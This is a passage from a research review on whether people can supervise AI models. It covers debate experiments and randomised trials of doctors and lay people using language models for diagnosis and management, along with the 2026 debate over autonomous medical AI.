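Reading arguments for both options is a simple form of debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a person judges. The method's premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the student's case, one copy might argue for a hangover and the other for a bleed. The second copy could support its case by pointing out that pain from a bleed usually peaks within seconds. The student could compare this with how quickly his headache came on, even though he can't diagnose a bleed.

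Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that researchers assign and that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use has the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But an ordinary chatbot gives its own answer, so it should be right much more often than an adviser assigned one at random.

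*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. Of the 68 judges from the United States, half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They judged a claim true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. During the rounds, the judges could ask questions, and the AI systems could cite sources that the researchers had supplied.

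In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims in the study covered ten topics in science and technology. Some topics were biomedical, such as 3D-printed organs, but none of the claims required a clinical decision.

| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
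| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims, all judges (Rahman and colleagues) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Science and technology claims (Carro and colleagues) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped both groups of judges about equally. The single adviser did the most harm to mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their sessions with it, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after the single adviser. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

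However, the comparison favours debate because the adviser was wrong so often. The results of Rahman and colleagues imply that judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% of the others. By the formula for assisted accuracy, judges would have scored as well with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time as they did with debate, if they had responded to it in the same way. A good chatbot that chose its own answers might well be right more often than that. When Recchia and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025, they knew of no published test in which human judges using any supervision method had outperformed people who consulted a leading modern model that chose its own answer.

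The results with Claude Opus 4.5 leave the same doubt. The judges in the debate group started below 50%, so part of their improvement may be a return to the level of guessing, and their final lead over the single-adviser group could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had five other commercial models judge the claims before seeing any debate, and they scored 85% to 93%. People who copied any of those models would have scored far higher than people who judged debates.

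Judges in Carro and colleagues' debate groups were right more often when they were more confident. Across all the debate groups, 61% of judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. These confident judges were still overconfident, but a supervisor could use their confidence to decide which answers to check first. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%, while letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

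Earlier research on debate has had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate has beaten consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it hasn't consistently done better than letting the judge answer directly. A medical equivalent might be two models quoting from a long patient record. The judge could easily check a quotation, but would need hours to read the whole record.

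In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and another looks for faults in it. Unlike in a debate with assigned sides, neither model has to defend an answer it has reason to think is wrong. The judge is a weaker AI model, and the aim is to produce better feedback for training. The paper also cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

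Reviewers can also supply the criticism. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) includes a questionnaire that shows people a section of a chatbot's answer to a medical question, along with comments from earlier reviewers, and asks whether the section contains incorrect information and whether any error matters to the patient. People can also answer that they can't judge the section without further research. This option is particularly useful for testing non-experts, because if they had to choose between "right" and "wrong", they couldn't show that they know the limits of their knowledge.

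### What would count as success in medicine

A non-expert may be able to supervise a medical chatbot usefully without knowing the right treatment, by recognising which of its answers a doctor should check. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 cases right and a non-expert refers 20 cases to a doctor, who corrects any errors in them. Choosing the 20 at random would leave about eight errors in the other 80 answers, while choosing 20 that include eight of the chatbot's ten errors would leave two. A study could therefore measure how many errors remain after a fixed number of referrals, and count missed emergencies separately.

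Her result should be compared with what the hospital could achieve without her. It could accept every answer from the best available model, or refer the 20 cases on which several models disagree or the chatbot is least confident. If referring those cases catches as many errors as she does, she adds nothing as a supervisor, even if she is much more accurate with the chatbot than without it.

Researchers should hide the answer key until the non-expert has finished checking, and ask her to say what she thinks is wrong with each answer she rejects. They can then compare her reasons with experts' notes like those in FindTheFlaws.

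Repeating the study on the same cases with a stronger model would also be useful. Because that model will make fewer mistakes, the researchers should measure the share of its mistakes that the non-expert catches, as well as how many of its right answers she rejects. If she catches eight of the weaker model's ten errors but only one of the stronger model's four, her method probably works mainly on crude mistakes. But with so few errors, the difference could easily be luck, so a convincing test of a very accurate model would need hundreds or even thousands of cases.

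## Doctors using language models on written cases

Doctors can check a chatbot's answer against their own training, so they should be harder to mislead than lay people and better at using good advice. Four randomised trials have tested how much a language model helps them on written cases. Ethan Goh, Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen worked on all four, so the trials share many methods and are easier to compare than most, but they may also share weaknesses. In three of them the doctors used versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI has long since replaced, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the trials still show much about how doctors treat advice.

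### Diagnosis with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine and 24 of them still in specialist training. They gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT with GPT-4. The control group could not use a language model, but both groups could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases.

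The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. The researchers also replaced phrases that would have given away a diagnosis, for example changing "livedo reticularis" to "purple, red, lacy rash".

For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps, such as tests. The rubric had 19 points. Each possible diagnosis could earn one point for being plausible, two for the findings that supported it and two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis was worth two points, and the next steps together were worth two. Two doctors marked every answer without knowing which group it came from.

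The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial can't rule out either a useful gain or a small loss. The doctors with GPT-4 got the final diagnosis right slightly more often, but that could also be due to chance.

When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92%. It was probably well ahead of the unassisted doctors, but its estimated lead of 16 points had an uncertainty range of 2 to 30 points because it answered only six cases, three times each.

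### Management with GPT-4

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues turned from diagnosis to management. They recruited 92 doctors, 67 fully qualified and 25 in training, and again gave half GPT-4 in addition to their normal references. The doctors had an hour for five cases, which the researchers revealed in stages.

The best plan in such cases often depends on the patient as much as on the disease. Suppose a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a hospital patient's lung. A patient who is unlikely to come back might need a biopsy at once, one who dislikes invasive procedures might prefer another kind of scan first, and one with a short life expectancy might only need repeat imaging. For each case, a panel of five doctors agreed on a rubric that gave points for every reasonable answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues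 (2024) explain in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that a score of 40% is therefore neither a pass nor a fail.

The doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment (margin 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. It wasn't clearly better than the unassisted doctors, because the margin on its 7.3-point lead (−0.7 to 15.4) includes zero.

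Some of the uplift may reflect longer answers. The rubric did not penalize wrong suggestions, so adding more suggestions could raise a doctor's score but never lower it, and the preprint acknowledges that verbosity alone might explain the result. In the published version, the researchers adjusted for answer length, and the uplift fell to 3.7 points (margin 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may overcorrect, because when a chatbot reminds a doctor of a test the patient needs, her answer gets both longer and better.

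The researchers also rated how much harm each answer could do, and found little difference with and without GPT-4. They judged severe harm possible in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. They rated harm highly likely in 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, but moderately likely in 8.5% with it and 11.4% without. The doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which matters when a clinic appointment may last only ten or fifteen.

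### A system that compares two opinions

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors in the diagnosis trial benefited little from GPT-4 because they didn't know how to prompt it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed this up in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the same six cases and rubric. They wrote long instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure, and tested this setup with 70 US doctors, 39 of them in training.

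In one version of the procedure, the AI gave a second opinion. The doctor first answered the case using her normal references, then pasted the whole case and her answers into the chat. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering her answers, and to list five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It then put both sets of diagnoses into one table, which showed whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, and gave a short critique of the evidence. The doctor read the table, could discuss it with the model, and then kept or changed her answers.

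If a doctor assessing the student's headache had listed only migraine and meningitis, the table might show subarachnoid haemorrhage as the AI's suggestion, with the sudden onset as evidence for it. She would then be unlikely to overlook that diagnosis, though she could still reject it.

In the other version, doctors pasted the case into the model and read its analysis before answering. They could ask for the combined table later. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to this version and 43 to the second-opinion version.

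| Trial | Unassisted doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2025 (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Two opinions, 2026 (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The 90% score for AI alone in Everett and colleagues' abstract seems to be the median of 89.5%, rounded up. The doctors' mean scores should be compared with the AI's mean, which was 87%. Neither group of assisted doctors scored clearly higher or lower than that.

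The trial had no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who were about to get a second opinion. Some of their gain may therefore come from thinking again, or from having put less effort into first answers that they knew they could change. But eight cases rose from zero to the full four points for the final diagnosis and next steps combined, which a second look without new information would probably not have achieved. In all, the second opinion raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

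The later trial suggests that whether language models help doctors diagnose depends on how the doctors use them. But in October 2026, Sánchez still described the 2024 diagnosis trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and readers who know only that trial will conclude that the models don't help.

### Generalists with GPT-5.4

The NOHARM trial by Wu and colleagues is the most relevant to current practice, because it used a recent model and drew on 100 cases instead of five or six. In the trial, 101 generalists wrote 606 management plans, 202 in each of three conditions: conventional resources, a chat window with GPT-5.4, and any tool they liked. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on these cases when the trial took place in April 2026, under instructions much like the doctors'. The NOHARM score penalises inappropriate suggestions, unlike the rubric in the management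 trial.

The doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the assisted doctors scored lower than the leading models did on their own. When doctors could choose their own tools, only some tools were associated with better plans, and that comparison can't separate a tool's effect from differences between the doctors who chose each tool.

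The chat records cover 222 cases and 72 of the 101 doctors, which suggests that more than a quarter of the doctors never sent the chatbot a message. The doctors who did message it averaged 1.8 messages per case. GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of her plan. Doctors also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how the doctors would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans the doctors actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone. That would be synergy, and it suggests that the doctors and the model made different mistakes.

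However, the calculation uses the advice GPT-5.4 gave in reply to what the doctors typed, so it doesn't show that a doctor would improve on a model given the full case and a good prompt. A second AI might also add the missing actions just as effectively as a doctor. When Wu and colleagues had models review each other's plans, teams of models from different companies made fewer harmful errors than a model reviewing its own work, as long as the last model in the sequence was a strong one.

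### Why doctors capture only part of the model's advantage

On the adjusted figures, using GPT-4 closed about an eighth of the gap between doctors and GPT-4 alone in the diagnosis trial, and nearly all of it in the management trial. The margins of error are too wide for either share to be reliable, but doctors clearly didn't get the full benefit of the models in the diagnosis and NOHARM trials.

Some doctors don't use the tool, which must have lowered the assisted scores in the NOHARM trial because the main analysis counts everyone who had access to the AI. But this can't explain the diagnosis trial, where the surviving chat records show that all 22 doctors used GPT-4. Short conversations are a less convincing explanation. In the NOHARM trial, doctors who sent more messages about a case did no better on it. They may have sent more messages about harder cases, which would hide a benefit, but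 nothing in the results suggests that doctors would do much better if they chatted for longer.

Poor prompts are a plausible cause, but none of these trials tested their effect separately. Goh and colleagues refined their own prompt over several rounds before giving GPT-4 the cases, while many of the doctors had hardly used a chatbot. Doctors who used a chatbot at least monthly gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but there were so few doctors that the difference could easily be due to chance.

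The system built by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing better prompts, but their trial differed from the earlier one in several ways. The system made doctors paste in the whole case, so they couldn't leave anything out. It also gave them evidence for and against each diagnosis, which the answer form asked for. The doctors were also more familiar with AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare three groups in the same trial: doctors using the ordinary chatbot, doctors pasting the whole case into the ordinary chatbot, and doctors using the new system.

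Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one thinks of or sees. The trial gives some evidence on this because it randomly assigned whether the doctor or the AI went first. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall than those who went first, which could be due to chance, but 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (margin 1.1 to 16). Doctors who went first may have found it harder to abandon an answer they had already chosen.

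The model also anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list included all three of a doctor's original diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. This was even though the instructions, quoted in the trial's 2025 preprint, told the model to finish its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration" of the doctor's. So a doctor who had settled on migraine might get a second opinion that partly repeated her own, and the AI's agreement would then make her more confident for no good reason.

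The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the doctors and how much from the model. The model's part would be easy to fix by running its analysis in a separate conversation and giving it the doctor's answers only afterwards.

The NOHARM chat records are direct evidence that doctors leave out good advice, but they don't show why. A doctor might disagree with a suggestion, miss it in a long reply, think it too obvious to write down, or want to move on to the next case. Researchers could find out by asking doctors to accept or reject each suggestion and give a reason.

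Simply encouraging doctors to trust AI more would be risky, because they accept bad advice as well as good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions alone and then with a model's recommendation. They became more accurate but also followed some of the wrong recommendations. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which even doctors with 20 hours of AI training scored lower when researchers deliberately added errors to the advice.

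### Whether the scores mean that doctors should step aside

GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while doctors using it scored 76%. Goh and colleagues nevertheless warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. The most important reason to take this warning seriously is that doctors had already prepared the cases GPT-4 received by questioning and examining the patients, ordering tests and picking out the facts that mattered.

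The rubric also rewards thoroughness. Suppose a doctor names three plausible diagnoses, lists all the findings that support each, and gets the final diagnosis and next steps completely right, but leaves the boxes for opposing evidence empty. She loses six of the 19 points and scores 68%, which is below the median for unassisted doctors. Doctors rarely write down the evidence against a diagnosis they have already dismissed, but a chatbot fills in every box, which may explain some of GPT-4's lead.

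Thoroughness can't be the whole explanation, because a second opinion from the AI raised doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps by about 15 percentage points, and the four points for those items don't depend on filling in boxes. Completeness can also matter to patients, since most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

Researchers wrote the prompts, and few doctors would write one as good, but a hospital only has to write a good prompt once for every doctor to use, which weakens the objection. The result also doesn't depend on one particular wording, because GPT-4 had a median score of 92% with one set of instructions and 89.5% with another.

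The small number of cases is a better reason for caution. Both trials of diagnosis used the same six, so the second trial confirms that GPT-4 does well on those six patients but provides little evidence about how it does on others. Both groups of researchers who marked the answers also relied largely on their own judgement, because only the final diagnosis had a fixed answer.

### Reviews of many experiments

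*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reduces the problem of small samples by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people. This loss shows a lack of synergy, but the AI may still have helped the people who used it.

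Part of the pattern is what we would expect if people can't tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who chooses more or less at random between the AI's answers and her own will score between the two, and so below the better one. That doesn't explain why people who were already better than the AI improved with its help. People who are better at a task are probably also better at noticing which of the AI's answers to ignore, and a doctor lacks that advantage when the model outperforms her.

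The preprint came out in May 2024, before any of the four trials of doctors had appeared in a journal. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, according to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026), so the average covers many tasks that have little in common with diagnosis.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies in clinical settings and similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. This fits the earlier finding that doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

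*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of language models. Clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and in the three studies that measured time they were no faster. The quality of clinical documents improved, but about 26% to 36% still contained factual errors or had comparable error rates, depending on the study. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

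All such reviews have the problem that researchers measure different things. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues examined 140 studies and found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. An average of a rubric score, a detection rate and a time saving is hard to interpret.

Evidence also suggests that people and AI can do better together when nobody has to choose between their answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining the answers of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses from written cases, because people and AI made different mistakes. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor sees the AI's answer and can overrule it. A hospital could instead record the doctor's diagnosis before she sees the AI's and combine the two by a fixed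 rule, but it would then have to decide who is responsible for the result.

### The 2026 dispute over physician review

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it is also better than people who use AI, so a doctor who checks its work would introduce more errors than she removes. They expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor on some tasks by 2030.

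Their evidence includes the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and GPT-4's 92% in the diagnosis trial. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override a computer's advice even when told it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies of this aversion found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also compare medicine to chess, where teams of people and computers were once the best players but had fallen behind computers alone by 2017.

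The chess comparison leaves out gathering information, which is the hardest part of many consultations. A chess program has the full position from the start, but a medical AI depends on someone to collect the facts about the patient. Emanuel and colleagues claim that AI is now better at gathering information too, but their evidence comes mostly from simulated patients.

They also treat evidence from old models selectively. epocrates, in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), notes that they dismiss a pooled analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on GPT-4's score of 92%, which also comes from an old model. The model's age does little to weaken their claim about AI alone, since newer models are stronger. It matters more for their claim about doctors using AI, because doctors may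 work differently with a newer model or a better-designed system.

The four trials had mixed results on whether doctors using AI do worse than the AI alone. The diagnosis trial and the NOHARM trial support the essay's claim that they do, and NOHARM is the more persuasive of the two because it used a recent model and many more cases. In the management trial and the trial of two opinions, assisted doctors did about as well as the AI alone. None of the four trials found that assisted doctors clearly did better.

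The doctors in these studies wrote their own answers with the AI's help. None of the studies tested review in the usual sense, where the reviewer receives a finished plan and approves or corrects it. Because leaving a suggestion in takes no effort, a reviewer might overrule fewer good suggestions but also let more mistakes through.

Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who helped write the essay, have a financial interest in the answer. Neal runs Curai Health, which offers care with AI, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics. These interests are a good reason to check their evidence, but not to reject it.

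John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that "physicians have to be in the loop". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. This is a fair point about patients' wishes and hands-on care, but it leaves open whether a doctor's review makes a written plan better or worse. Emanuel and colleagues agree that people will still have to carry out physical procedures.

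Ranji, one of the NOHARM researchers, raises a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that a better diagnosis score may not lead to better health. Ranji points out that hospitals have often improved a measurable part of care, such as following a guideline, without making patients healthier, and wants comparisons with real patients before anyone replaces doctors. The same objection applies to evidence favouring doctors with AI, since their higher scores also come from written cases.

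Other doctors found the essay's central claim less outrageous. The physician and commentator Vinay Prasad called it "absolutely possible" and was surprised that anyone would disagree. A few months earlier, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a *BMJ* journal, had accepted that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI. It compared such tasks, however, to licensing exams that cover only part of a doctor's work. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a larger role for AI delays discussion of how to use and pay for it.

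Researchers could settle much of the dispute by having an AI write plans for a large set of cases, sending a random half to doctors for review, and counting the errors that remain in each half. They would need to weight the errors by severity, because a doctor who spoils more plans than she corrects makes the plans less accurate overall, but most patients would still want her to review theirs if the mistakes she catches could kill and the ones she introduces only lead to unnecessary blood tests.

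## How the same assistance affects people of different expertise

A doctor who reviews an AI's answers is useful only if she notices mistakes that someone with less training would miss. Researchers can test whether training has this effect by giving similar help to people with different amounts of training and comparing how they perform when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues did this with photographs of skin in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). The journal version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

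### Moles for lay people, skin diseases for doctors

In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Half of the photographs in the pool showed melanomas. Participants first learned the usual warning signs, such as an irregular border, and practised on examples. The researchers chose each person's 12 photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten.

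In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians (with an average of six years' experience) and 320 medical students looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up without treatment), Lyme disease or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

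Each participant received the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms, chosen at random:

- the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it, with no explanation
- a heat map, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that most influenced the model
- three similar photographs that shared the predicted diagnosis
- a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the diagnosis from a separate image model, whether right or wrong, and told it only to list reasons for that diagnosis. They acknowledge that these instructions may have made it sound more confident. A chatbot that chooses its own diagnosis might flag some of its mistakes as uncertain.

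The lay people's and doctors' results are hard to compare because their tasks were different. The lay people judged moles by choosing between two answers, and were right 69.7% of the time without AI. The doctors could enter any of hundreds of diseases, and their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Neither group did the other's task, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between them the AI closed. Only the doctors and the students did the same task, but the students already had some medical training.

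### What the AI did to each group's accuracy

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each form of assistance. The doctors' figures are for their first diagnosis.

| Form of assistance | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Doctors, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
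| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

The AI raised lay people's overall accuracy to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying its answers. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, which they had often mistaken for melanomas. Their accuracy on actual melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

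Written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, neither the extra benefit nor the extra harm is clear by itself. But the gap between results with right and wrong advice was 11 points wider with the explanations (uncertainty range 1 to 22), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The break-even accuracy, below which the AI would lower lay people's scores, is about 61% to 63% for all four forms of assistance. If the written explanations had helped people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, their break-even accuracy should have been clearly lower than that of the diagnosis alone. Instead, the explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

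For example, the AI called one harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the argument sounded reasonable. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were faint or only partly present. Even its poor explanations could be persuasive. When the AI's answer was right but dermatologists rated the explanation as low quality, GPT-4V's explanations raised accuracy by 9 points more than similar photographs did, and by 12 points more than heat maps.

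The doctors gained much more. The share of images they diagnosed correctly rose from 11.5% to about 33% counting only their first diagnosis, and from 16.1% to about 60% counting any of their three. They gained most from the diagnosis alone and least from the written explanations, but that eight-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI raised lay people's average confidence by less than two points. But when the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. Among doctors, written explanations strengthened this link, raising the correlation from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors were wary of GPT-4V's arguments, so they thought harder about them.

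### Whether the doctors caught the AI's errors

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about two points. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT News that "clinicians caught AI errors". The small change doesn't establish that they did, because the doctors had few correct answers that the AI's errors could have changed.

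If people adopt the AI's answer in a random 30% of cases and otherwise keep their own, then when the AI is wrong they lose 30% of the right answers they would have given. Lay people who are right 70% of the time lose 21 percentage points, while doctors who are right 11.5% of the time lose only about 3.5. The doctors therefore appear to resist bad advice, even though both groups defer equally often.

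Doctors can also defer to a wrong AI answer without changing their scores. For example, a doctor whose patient has Lyme disease may first think of eczema, then switch to pityriasis rosea because the AI suggests it. Both diagnoses are wrong, so her score does not change. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the AI's specific mistake.

Xu and colleagues instead called participants "deferential" if all their right answers were on images that the AI also got right. But each doctor saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. Someone with 11.5% accuracy would miss all of them about three quarters of the time even without seeing the AI's answers. For doctors, the label therefore often reflects a lack of knowledge rather than trust in the AI.

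The medical students provide better evidence because they did the same task. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely than doctors to be deferential (margin 0.4 to 13), and people who knew less about skin disease were also more likely to be. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes resistance to bad advice as growing directly with clinical experience. That is plausible, but a small difference between two groups is weak support for it, especially when the measure partly reflects knowledge.

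Resistance to an AI's mistakes may also depend on how accurate the AI is. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which primary care doctors were less accurate on images of dark skin than on images of light skin. The difference shrank when they used an AI that was 84% accurate but grew with one that was 47% accurate. Xu and colleagues think doctors may be more likely to accept a weak AI's mistakes on images they find difficult.

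### When the non-experts are also clinicians

Some studies of "non-experts" include no lay people. In *DermFM-Zero*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about four million skin images and image descriptions, then tested whether it helped clinicians.

In one study, 30 general practitioners from Australia, China and Europe each diagnosed skin conditions from photographs and proposed a plan. They then saw an AI model's three most likely diagnoses and could change their answers. The correct diagnosis was among the practitioners' own three most likely in 26.6% of cases before they saw the model's suggestions and 48.2% after. The study had no control group that reconsidered the cases without AI, but rethinking alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

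Their management improved less. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 50.4% to 59.2%, and the share of potentially harmful ones fell from 40.0% to 34.1%.

In another study, Yan and colleagues asked 34 clinicians to judge possible skin cancers from an ordinary and a magnified photograph of each. The researchers classed 18 as non-experts and 16 as experts based on competency, but a diagram in the paper labels all of them "dermatologists". The results therefore can't show whether a lay person with AI could match a specialist.

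| | Non-experts alone | Non-experts with AI | Experts alone | Experts with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis | 45.0% | 58.6% | 54.9% | 64.8% |
| Appropriate management | 66.6% | 69.5% | 73.6% | 75.9% |

Non-experts with AI outscored experts without it by 3.7 points on diagnosis, but the groups were small enough that this lead could be due to chance. AI closed 137% of the non-experts' gap with unassisted experts in diagnosis and 41% in management. Training still mattered when both groups had AI, because the experts improved too. Their lead in diagnosis narrowed from about ten points to six.

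AI assistance helps people less when they already perform better than the AI. Yan and colleagues compared the model alone with 1,090 clinicians on similar pairs of images. The model scored 71.7%, against 59.6% for general practitioners and 69.4% for dermatologists. But clinicians with more than three years' experience in dermatology outscored it by one or two points.

A randomised trial cited in *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* also found the largest gain among the least trained. AI raised the accuracy of non-expert physicians from 43.8% to 53.9%. Among those training in fields other than dermatology, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 54.7%, which almost eliminated their disadvantage.

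### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

The clearest way to test whether doctors catch a language model's errors is to insert errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

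Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (margin 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably closer to 40 points. The training didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it helped.

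The trial also had no group that worked without AI. On the patients with planted errors, the doctors received bad advice and missed out on good advice, and the 14-point difference combines the two effects. They may have done worse than they would have alone, but the trial didn't measure this.

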